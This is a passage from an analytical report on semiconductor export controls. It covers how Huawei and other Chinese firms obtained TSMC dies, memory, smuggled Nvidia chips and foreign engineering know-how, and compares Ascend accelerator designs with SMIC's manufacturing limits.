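Analysts can examine only the samples that somebody managed to buy. Opening a sample shows who made its dies, but rarely who ordered them or how they got to China.

### TSMC dies in Ascend chips

Early reports said SMIC had made the Ascend 910B, the successor to Huawei's 2019 accelerator. In October 2024 TechInsights took one apart and found a TSMC die, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. It had also received a suspicious order for a chip resembling the 910B, according to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

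The customer under suspicion was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. A die that TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct business links with Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Estimates of the quantity vary. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). The House Select Committee on China (2025) put the number at nearly three million. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by TechPowerUp, estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo.

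These figures are roughly consistent. If a 7 nm wafer costs about $10,000, which is a typical price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. The dies measure about 665 mm² each, so some 80 fit on a wafer, or four million in all. With 0.1 faults per square centimetre, a plausible rate for TSMC, the yield formula gives

e^(−0.1 × 6.65) ≈ 51%

or about two million dies without a fault. Huawei could also use many of the others by switching off their faulty blocks, so a total near three million is possible.

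Huawei's next accelerator, the 910C, puts two dies in one package. TechInsights took apart several in 2025 and found TSMC dies and an older type of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis wrote that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies, although SMIC had its own 7 nm process.

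This is strong evidence that TSMC made most of the dies in early 910Cs. It doesn't show that SMIC made none, since the samples were few and Huawei may have used up its TSMC dies first. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, went further in December 2025. Arguing against selling H200s to China, he wrote that it was far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all". Huawei has since put the Ascend 950 into mass production, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make much more of it.

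The Sophgo orders gave Huawei a few million working dies, probably far more than SMIC could have supplied at the time. With them, Huawei could put Ascend chips in front of customers and use their complaints to improve its CANN software. SMIC learned nothing about manufacturing from the orders, because TSMC made the dies in Taiwan.

Washington took two years to deal with the wider problem. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation. Moolenaar later praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable, but he cited this report, which described only a possible penalty. According to Alper, the Biden administration had issued a rule in January 2025 requiring foundries to scrutinise orders from possible front companies. After the Trump administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce a related rule, it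 was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. Moolenaar was still asking BIS to settle the question in August 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

Until November 19 of that year, TSMC could check whether a Chinese customer's design was slow enough to fall outside the controls, and then make it without a licence. BIS now presumes that such chips are controlled. TSMC has told affected Chinese customers that it will halt orders at 16 nm and below unless they get a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). A person with direct knowledge said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until that date; some of those orders may have been legal.

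### Memory bought before the rule

Chinese companies obtained much of their high-bandwidth memory legally. BIS didn't restrict it until December 2024, and the industry had expected the rule for months. By one estimate, Chinese buyers had accumulated about 13 million stacks by then, many of them from Samsung. The 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million chips.

This happened more because controls on memory came late than because enforcement failed, since the 2022 rules did not cover memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei has also obtained smuggled memory since the memory rule took effect, and assumes in its production model that the stockpile will run out in 2026.

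CXMT's engineers probably took foreign stacks apart to see how the dies connect. But a finished stack reveals little about how its maker learned to bond the layers reliably, which is the difficult part. The stockpile helped CXMT mainly by letting Huawei keep selling accelerators while CXMT learned.

### Nvidia chips diverted to China

Smuggled Nvidia accelerators go mostly to AI companies and data centres, not to chipmakers. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At about $25,000 each, 140,000 accelerators would be worth $3.5 billion. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth had entered China in three months of 2025, a rate of about $4 billion a year. The two estimates cover different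 years and use different methods, so their rough agreement makes them slightly more credible.

American prosecutors were slow to bring large cases, but have brought several since 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. They allege that the three helped to sell about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent many on to China.

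The size of the second case casts some doubt on the estimates. If one channel carried anything like $2.5 billion in two years, either the total flow is larger than analysts thought or a few channels account for most of it. But the indictment's figure covers everything sold to the intermediary, which may have kept some of the servers.

In November the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Their joint statement was mainly about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that Commerce began investigating in 2024 as a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges.

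Diverted accelerators give Chinese companies more computing power, which weakens attempts to limit it, but they add little to Chinese design knowledge. Chinese engineers could legally buy Nvidia's A100 until 2022 and examine it, and Nvidia publishes a good deal about the architecture of its newer chips. Smuggling may even slow Huawei slightly, because it leaves fewer customers using Ascend chips and finding faults in their software.

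### Engineers hired from TSMC and Samsung

SMIC depended on foreign experience from the beginning. Richard Chang, who had worked at Texas Instruments and run a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought, founded it in Shanghai in 2000 and hired more than a hundred people from TSMC. TSMC sued, accusing SMIC of also taking process documents, and SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. TSMC soon sued again. After a California jury found against SMIC in 2009, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC a stake in the company.

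The best-known recruit, Liang Mong-song, came later. He studied at Berkeley and spent 17 years at TSMC, where he became one of the heads of research. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had started making 14 nm chips, slightly before TSMC began making its equivalent. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, which began mass production at 14 nm two years later.

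In December 2020 Liang offered to resign in a dispute over a new board appointment. In his letter he said that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 nm to 7 nm in three years, which he thought would take most companies ten. He had every reason to praise himself, but SMIC did go on to ship 7 nm chips, and two different companies made unusually fast progress after he arrived. Both were also spending heavily and already had thousands of engineers, so his contribution is hard to measure.

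TSMC's leading process was 40 nm when Liang left, so he can't have brought its 7 nm recipe to Shanghai. But he knew how to develop a process: which experiments to run first, which problems can wait, and how to organise the people doing the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi would call this tacit knowledge, and export controls did little to restrict it. The October 2022 rule on American staff didn't apply to a Taiwanese citizen, and Taiwan's courts could enforce his contract only for a limited time.

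### Stolen documents

Trade-secret cases provide some of the best evidence on what documents are worth, because courts record what a defendant took and where it went.

| Owner and alleged recipient | What was at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Micron; Taiwan's UMC and China's Fujian Jinhua | Memory designs and processes | UMC pleaded guilty in the United States in 2020 and paid $60 million. An American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 |
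| ASML; a former engineer's company | Software for improving the patterns on masks | ASML won $845 million in 2019. The defendant went bankrupt |
| Samsung; CXMT | Process for 18 nm memory | A former manager received seven years at his first trial in 2025. Prosecutors charged ten more people that December |
| SK Hynix; Huawei | Documents on reducing defects | A former employee received 18 months in 2024 |

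Few of these outcomes would deter a determined company. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), the engineer in the ASML case still operates in Beijing with state support, despite the judgment. Individuals within reach of the courts do go to prison. In two well-known recent cases, the secrets weren't bound for China. A Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in 2025 for passing ASML and NXP information to Russia, and Taiwanese prosecutors traced a leak of TSMC's 2 nm technology to a Japanese toolmaker.

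The Jinhua and CXMT cases come close to testing the theories of tacit knowledge. Jinhua was about to start making memory when the US government put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the new factory did not start production on schedule. Any documents Jinhua had did not make up for the missing machines and support.

CXMT kept its access to most foreign tools, and it had hired people from Samsung. South Korean prosecutors allege that one of them copied hundreds of process steps by hand, and that other recruits then adapted the steps to CXMT's equipment. In 2023 CXMT became the first Chinese company to mass-produce memory of this class. If the prosecutors are right, the copied steps were valuable because CXMT had the people and machines to use them. But prosecutors have an interest in making the theft look decisive, and CXMT had already done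 years of development work by then.

### The reported EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The machine could generate EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. Reuters relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, though job advertisements, patent filings and auction listings supported parts of its report.

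The Chinese government runs the project and Huawei coordinates it. The team includes recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, some of whom work under false names. From 2019, China offered semiconductor specialists abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose group in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters' sources thought that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

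The laboratory also films about 100 recent graduates at their desks as they take apart components of lithography machines and put them back together. They earn a bonus if they succeed. The components come partly from older ASML machines and secondhand markets. Learning this way is slow, but it could preserve some of the ASML veterans' knowledge after they stop working.

Optics are the Chinese team's main weakness. An EUV machine focuses its light with mirrors that the German company Zeiss takes months to make, and the team has struggled to find anything comparable. ASML's engineers know how the mirrors fit into a machine, but they don't necessarily know how to polish them. This division of knowledge seems to protect ASML, as it protects the F-35 from any single defector, because suppliers hold much of the know-how behind ASML's machines.

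In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion DUV machines, which print through a layer of water (Potkin, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*). The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). In September the Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). Chinese toolmakers therefore seem to depend on foreign optics even for this older technology.

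In October the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Its output was 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, while ASML's customers began volume production with sources of about 250 watts. A weaker source requires longer exposures, so a factory using this one would produce very few wafers a day.

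Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed two South Korean professors who suspected that announcements like this one serve other purposes. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might be trying to persuade the West that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results. Their doubts apply less to the Shenzhen machine, which the government tried to keep secret, but nobody has reported a working chip from it. People close to the project expected one around 2030, and the experts Jo consulted doubted that China would have a viable machine within ten years.

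### What Chinese companies learned legally

Huawei's designers could get most of what they needed without stealing anything. In 2014 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the French institute Inria published DianNao, one of the first modern designs for a neural-network accelerator, which Google's engineers cited in the 2017 paper on their own chip. Members of the Chinese group founded Cambricon, which supplied the neural-network unit in Huawei's 2017 phone processor under license. Huawei soon replaced the unit with its own design.

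Foreign companies also licensed designs to Chinese companies. Huawei licensed the architecture of its phone and server processors from the British company Arm. In 2016 AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, set up a joint venture that licensed AMD's server processor designs to the Chinese company Hygon for $293 million. The US government put Hygon on the Entity List in 2019, but Hygon kept the designs it already had and has continued to develop them.

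RISC-V, an instruction set that originated at Berkeley in 2010, is free for anyone to use. An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor understands. The foundation that maintains RISC-V moved from the United States to Switzerland in about 2020, partly because members worried about trade restrictions. Sophgo, Alibaba and many others have designed RISC-V processors. But companies that use an instruction set still have to do the hard work of designing a fast chip, and it doesn't help them manufacture one.

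Chinese chipmakers could also buy manufacturing know-how until fairly recently. IBM licensed a 45 nm process to SMIC in 2007. In 2015 SMIC set up a joint company to develop a 14 nm process with Huawei, Qualcomm and imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the world's chipmakers. CXMT built its early memory technology on files from Qimonda, a German manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2009. Toolmakers' engineers worked inside Chinese factories every day, and TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix trained thousands of Chinese staff at their plants in China.

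These arrangements probably taught Chinese chipmakers more than theft did. They lasted for years, and the foreign partners had an interest in making them work, as RCA did when it trained Taiwan's first chip engineers. Governments have closed most of them since 2018, but the engineers trained through them are still in China, and many are in their forties with long careers ahead.

### What detected cases leave out

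Court files and teardowns cover only the transfers that were detected. Investigators can find a printed document or a die with TSMC's dimensions, but an engineer who tells a colleague the right temperature for one step from memory leaves no trace. Detected cases therefore probably overstate how much of the theft consists of copying files.

The Sophgo orders came to light because a private firm bought an accelerator and cut it open, more than a year after TSMC began making the dies. If Huawei had kept those chips in its own data centres, outsiders might never have learned of them. The number of similar orders that went unnoticed is unknown. TSMC's later Chinese customers show that an order from a chip designer needn't look suspicious.

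The number of prosecutions also rises when officials try harder. The two American departments boast in their joint statement of an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration, which mostly reflects enforcement. Victims and prosecutors also have opposite incentives. A company may hide a theft to protect its reputation, while a prosecutor may value a stolen file at everything its owner spent on research.

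The chips themselves offer partial evidence of copying. TechInsights examined SMIC's first 7 nm-class chip in 2022 and called its process a close copy of TSMC's. SMIC could have learned the process from stolen files, from former TSMC staff, or by measuring TSMC's chips as TechInsights does. SMIC's N+3 process looks less like a copy. It places gate contacts over the active part of the transistor, which Intel had done without EUV and which SMIC's engineers couldn't have learned from the files for TSMC's 7 nm process.

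## What Huawei can design and what its partners can manufacture

In 2019 Huawei could already design an AI accelerator close to the best in the world. Its later chips compare less well with Nvidia's, but the specifications alone are not enough to explain why, because every chip depends on both what its designers know and what a factory can make. The Ascend chips make it possible to partly separate these two factors, because Huawei kept its designers but lost access to the factory that made its chips.

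### The Ascend 910 and the loss of TSMC

Comparing the Ascend 910 with Nvidia's A100 is the best test of Huawei's designers, because neither company had a manufacturing advantage. TSMC made both chips on 7 nm processes, the Ascend 910 in 2019 and the A100 in 2020.

Huawei's engineers described the chip at Hot Chips, an industry conference, in August 2019. It has 32 cores of a type that Huawei calls Da Vinci. Each core has a grid of multipliers that does 8,192 operations on 16-bit numbers in one tick of the chip's clock, which ticks about a billion times a second:

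32 × 8,192 × 10⁹ ≈ 262 trillion operations a second

Huawei rated the Ascend 910 at 256 trillion operations a second, about twice the speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time. Nvidia's later A100 reached 312 trillion, but on an 826 mm² die, while the 910's two logic dies total about 624 mm². The 910 was therefore slightly faster per square millimetre, at 0.41 trillion operations a second against 0.38. This suggests that Huawei's designers were about as good as Nvidia's. It doesn't prove they were better, because Nvidia also had to use some of its chip's area for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need.

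Huawei soon claimed that thousands of 910s had trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 59.8 seconds, beating a record of 69.8 seconds, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei extends AI footprint with launch of world fastest training cluster*. TechInsights later compared the 910 with the A100 more carefully, using MLPerf, a benchmark to which companies submit results under common rules. With 512 chips each, the 910 reached about 90% of the A100's score. ResNet-50 is tiny compared with today's language models, and engineers had spent years tuning software for it, so the result is better evidence about the chip than about Huawei's software.

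TechInsights also noted that the sanctions had stopped Huawei from moving to a 5 nm process, and thought the company could not achieve its AI ambitions until it resolved them. Huawei released a successor, the 910B, but its known samples contain the TSMC dies that arrived through Sophgo, so Huawei continued to depend on TSMC for several years.

### The Ascend line since 2019

The table compares the Ascend chips with three of Nvidia's. Speeds are in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. The figures for chips up to 2024 come mostly from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, and those for the 950 and later Ascend chips are Huawei's own.

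| Chip | Date | Dies made by | Process | Speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 | 2019 | TSMC | 7 nm | 0.26 at 16-bit | 32 GB | 1.3 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | 2022 | TSMC, perhaps also SMIC | 7 nm | 0.38 at 16-bit | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | TSMC, perhaps also SMIC | 7 nm | 0.75 at 16-bit | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | SMIC | N+3 | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
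| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | SMIC | N+3 | 1 at 8-bit, 2 at 4-bit | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 (2025 plan) | 2027 | SMIC | N+3 | 2 at 8-bit, 4 at 4-bit | 288 GB | At least 8 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 (2025 plan) | Late 2028 | SMIC | Probably N+4 | 4 at 8-bit, 8 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | TSMC | 5 nm class | 1 at 16-bit, 2 at 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | TSMC | 5 nm class | 2.5 at 16-bit, 13.5 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
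| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | TSMC | N3P | About 35 at 4-bit | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Chip speeds are comparable only at the same number of bits. A chip that stores each number in fewer bits calculates faster but less precisely, and halving the bits usually makes it roughly twice as fast. AI companies have moved from 16 bits to 8, and increasingly to 4, as they have learned how much precision their models can do without. The 910C has no hardware for the kind of 8-bit numbers used in training. Huawei added that hardware in the 950.

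Huawei gave up speed per chip when it moved from TSMC's dies in the 910C to SMIC's in the 950. With each chip using the number format that suits it, the 910C does 76% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, and the 950 does 51%. Much of the gap is due to logic area, which is about 1,330 mm² in the 910C and about 800 mm² in the 950. Per square millimetre, the 950 is about 11% faster.

Huawei has published its plans since 2025. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised a new chip generation every year with twice the computing power of the last. He also repeated his view that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time".

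Huawei's 960 chip will now come in two versions, like the 950, and in September 2026 the company brought one of them forward. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets Nvidia* (2026), the 960DT, for training and for generating answers, is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR will also be twice as fast at 4 bits as expected, which would make it about 8 petaflops. Huawei plans further chips every year until 2029.

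The new date puts the 960DT only one quarter behind the 950DT. This is a plausible design schedule, because both chips use SMIC's N+3 process and the designers don't have to wait for a new one. Supplying the chip is harder, because manufacturing has not kept up with design. In early December Huawei asked prospective 960DT customers to supply their own high-bandwidth memory, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026).

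### SMIC's processes

SMIC calls its advanced processes N+1, N+2 and so on. The first two are 7 nm-class processes, and Epoch AI describes N+3 as SMIC's leading process in mass production. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as TSMC's N3P.

SMIC can probably push repeated DUV exposures a little further. Epoch AI expects SMIC's N+4 process to raise density by about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and doesn't expect SMIC to go beyond a 5 nm-class process before the end of the decade. TSMC plans a 1.6 nm-class process for 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one for 2029, so it should keep its roughly twofold advantage throughout.

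SMIC also gets fewer good dies from each wafer. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman cited reports that its 7 nm yield was below 50%, while TSMC's was 90%. Yield falls as dies get larger, so these figures mean little without the die size. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield on a phone processor. At the fault rate this implies, 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies would work, and 18% of dies as large as the 910C's.

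### How much of the gap comes from the factory

The Ascend 950 and the H100 have almost the same logic area, about 800 mm² and 814 mm², but at 8 bits the 950 does 1 petaflop and the H100 does 2. The difference in transistor density is too small to explain this gap on its own. TSMC's N3P process is about twice as dense as N+3, but TSMC makes the H100 on an older 5 nm-class process, for which analysts usually give a density of about 138 million transistors per mm², only 1.2 times that of N+3.

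A fairer calculation splits the difference in speed into three factors:

speed ratio = area ratio × density ratio × everything else

The next table does this for four Nvidia chips, with each chip's figures divided by those of the Ascend 950. The RTX Pro 6000 is a workstation card from the same generation as the B300, and both are made on a 5 nm-class process.

| Nvidia chip and number format | Speed | Logic area | Density | Everything else |
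|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| RTX Pro 6000, 4-bit | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B300, 4-bit | 6.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 17.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

Manufacturing limits also mostly explain the 950's area, because Huawei seems to have kept the chip small to improve yield. Area and density together account for a factor of about four in the gap with Rubin, leaving another factor of about four that they don't explain.

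That remainder depends heavily on what a chip is for, so it would be wrong to call it Huawei's weakness in design. The two Nvidia chips from the same generation get 0.9 and 2.8, although the same company's engineers designed both and the manufacturing process is nearly the same. Nvidia gave the B300 many more units for 4-bit arithmetic, while the workstation card also has to draw graphics. The remainder also includes effects of manufacturing, because smaller transistors use less energy, so a designer can run more of them at once, and faster, before the chip overheats.

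The density figures are also uncertain. They describe the tightest blocks a process can print, and large areas of real chips are less dense. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, an average of 98 million per square millimetre, well below the 138 million given for its process. Huawei hasn't published a transistor count for the 950. For its 2025 phone processor, it reports a density of 155 million per square millimetre, 37% more than Epoch AI's figure for N+3, presumably because the two count differently. If 155 million were the right figure to compare with 138 million, density would explain none of the H100's advantage.

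All the speeds are also theoretical maximums, and the arithmetic can't show how well Huawei's designers would do with a 3 nm process. The 910 and the A100 are still the only pair made in the same factory, and since then Nvidia has worked for six more years with the companies that build the largest models.

Chinese commentators mostly see the problem as one of manufacturing. The economist Liu Gang told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that China had made significant progress in high-end design but lagged in advanced manufacturing, and that an innovative architecture wasn't enough if capacity couldn't keep up (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The admission is notable in a newspaper that usually presents Chinese industry at its best, but it also flatters the chip designers.

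### Smaller dies and cheaper memory

Huawei's designers have adapted the Ascend line to what their suppliers can make. The 950 uses smaller dies, so at the fault rate assumed above, a wafer yields about 25 chips instead of about 7 of the 910C's size. Each 950 is slower, but the wafer as a whole provides more than twice as much computing power.

They also split the 950 into two products according to memory. When a language model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt, a stage that engineers call prefill, and then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which they call decode. Prefill is mostly arithmetic. In decode, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every step. Suppose the parameters fill 128 GB and the chip reads all of them each time. At the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s this takes

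128 / 1,600 = 0.08 seconds

and at the 950DT's 4 TB/s it takes 0.032 seconds. Real systems serve many users with each pass and often read only part of the model, but the slower chip stays at a disadvantage of up to 2.5 times.

The 950PR is therefore meant for prefill and for recommending products or videos, which also needs little bandwidth. Huawei describes the chip's memory as a low-cost type of HBM that it designed itself. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM, because the memory modules in a purported photograph of the chip seem too far from the logic, and the bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the ordinary memory used in phones. At the start of 2026, China's CXMT could already make LPDDR in quantity but was making very little HBM.

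Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that, at assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the $20,000 price was right before the increase, the 950DT is now the worse buy on both measures for customers allowed to buy either chip.

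The designers' next idea is a wider connection. Memory bandwidth is the number of wires times the speed of each wire, so slow memory can match fast memory if it has more wires. HBM4, the newest standard, has 2,048 wires per stack. Peddie reports that Huawei's researchers will describe a stack with 4,096 at a conference in February 2027. At 4 billion bits a second per wire, it would carry 2 TB/s, as much as an HBM4 stack running at 8 billion. But a factory would have to bond twice as many connections without a fault, and a conference paper would show only that the stack works in a laboratory.

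### Joining thousands of chips

Eric Xu acknowledged in 2025 that a single Ascend couldn't match Nvidia's chips, according to the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in one rack.

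Huawei knows a great deal about networking from thirty years of making telecoms equipment. Copper cables carry a lot of data but can reach only from one cabinet to the next, while optical cables reach further but fail more often. Xu claimed that Huawei's engineers had redesigned the optical parts and the communication protocol, made the links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked those figures. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 of the systems to over 370 customers, but did not give their sizes.

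The first drawback is higher electricity use. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about 560 kW, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, while running about 1.7 times as fast. Each calculation therefore takes more than twice as much energy. China has plentiful, cheap electricity, so this matters less there than it would in the United States.

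Communication gets harder as the system grows. The CloudMatrix 384 has a non-blocking network, meaning that every chip can send data to any other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and was due at the end of 2026. No company can build a non-blocking network of that size at a reasonable cost, so Huawei arranged it in layers: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight such groups. Nearby chips exchange data quickly, but traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested.

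Huawei advertises 2 TB/s of bandwidth for each chip, counting both directions. In a layered network, this is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the network, and data may travel more slowly to a distant chip. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish the more useful figure, which is how fast one half of the system can send data to the other half.

Xu claimed that the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in the same year. On paper, this is roughly right. At 4-bit precision, the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips at 2 petaflops each total about 16,400 petaflops, while the Nvidia system's 72 Rubin chips at 35 petaflops each total about 2,500. But Huawei uses 114 chips for every Nvidia chip to get 6.5 times the speed. Nvidia's customers can also buy several racks and connect them over a slower network.

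A system with more parts also breaks down more often. If each chip failed once in five years, a 72-chip rack would lose a chip about every 25 days and a full SuperPoD would lose four or five a day, not counting failures in cables and switches.

How much these drawbacks matter depends on the workload. Many recent language models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only a few of the model's many parts. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips gives each chip less to hold, and the messages between chips are mostly tiny, which suits a network with many links of modest bandwidth. Such a network is much less suited to training that constantly moves large blocks of data between distant chips.

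The planned size of Huawei's next system is unclear. In 2025, Huawei planned a SuperPoD of 15,488 Ascend 960 chips. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), a Taiwanese report, puts the new version at 4,096 chips and cites experts who blame the smaller size on shortages of factory capacity and memory. Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) still gives 15,488 chips, with a total of 120,000 petaflops.

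That total is about 7.7 petaflops per chip, which fits the faster 960PR, so the smaller system may be for the 960DT. A system of 4,096 chips at 4 petaflops each would match the total computing power of the SuperPoD of 8,192 950s, with half as many chips to connect. The smaller size may reflect a shortage, as the Taiwanese report suggests, or a sensible choice by engineers who found the larger network hard to use.

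### Stacking logic

Huawei can improve its chips only so much by making packages larger. According to Epoch AI, the planned fourfold increase in speed from the 950 to the 970 has to come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package, because N+4 adds so little density. After that, Huawei plans to stack dies using a method its engineers call LogicFolding. They split a block of logic between two dies and bond one on top of the other, so the chip covers less area and some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of along a long wire across the die.

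To join the layers, a factory presses tiny copper pads on one wafer directly onto matching pads on the other, which is called hybrid bonding. The solder bumps that connect HBM layers are too large and too far apart to use here. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips, and Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The export controls also don't cover most of the bonding and alignment machines. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, sold 27% of its output to China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter.

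Huawei is starting with phone processors. For the first of them, in 2026, it claims 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% faster clock. The first folded Ascend, the 990, isn't due until 2030.

The wait is mostly about yield and heat. A machine that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies, so both dies in a pair have to work. Epoch AI calculates that with a 70% yield on each phone die, about half of the pairs work:

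0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

With 800 mm² accelerator dies, of which 12% work, only about 1% of pairs bonded without testing would work. A factory could avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but this is slower and makes alignment harder. Heat is also a bigger problem for accelerators than for phone processors, because an accelerator gives off hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one.

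By 2031 Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process using 5 nm-class transistors. Even if it succeeds, the comparison will overstate SMIC's manufacturing ability. Folding puts more transistors above each square millimetre of the package, but SMIC still has to print every layer, so it gets no more transistors from each wafer. The method helps most with speed and power, and doesn't ease a shortage of wafers. Nvidia also reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using much denser transistors.

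A logic die receives its data through connections along its edges. If its sides double in length, its area and computing capacity quadruple but its perimeter only doubles, so larger dies get less data for each calculation. Stacking memory on top of the logic could deliver data across the whole surface, an advantage that a denser process can't offer. Huawei's engineers hope to stack memory this way eventually.

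### Chinese design software

LogicFolding also needs electronic design automation (EDA) software that can place one circuit across two layers and check signal timing between them. Epoch AI lists EDA software among the advances Huawei still needs for its 2031 target.

Chinese EDA companies are much smaller than the three main suppliers, which by most estimates have around 80% of the Chinese market. The largest, Empyrean, started with software for display panels and analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound or voltage, and offers a complete set of programs for both. Its tools for large digital chips, which include all AI accelerators, cover only some of the design steps. Washington put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024. Other Chinese firms specialise in one step each, such as modelling transistors or simulating packages, so a designer who combines their tools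 has to make programs from several companies work together.

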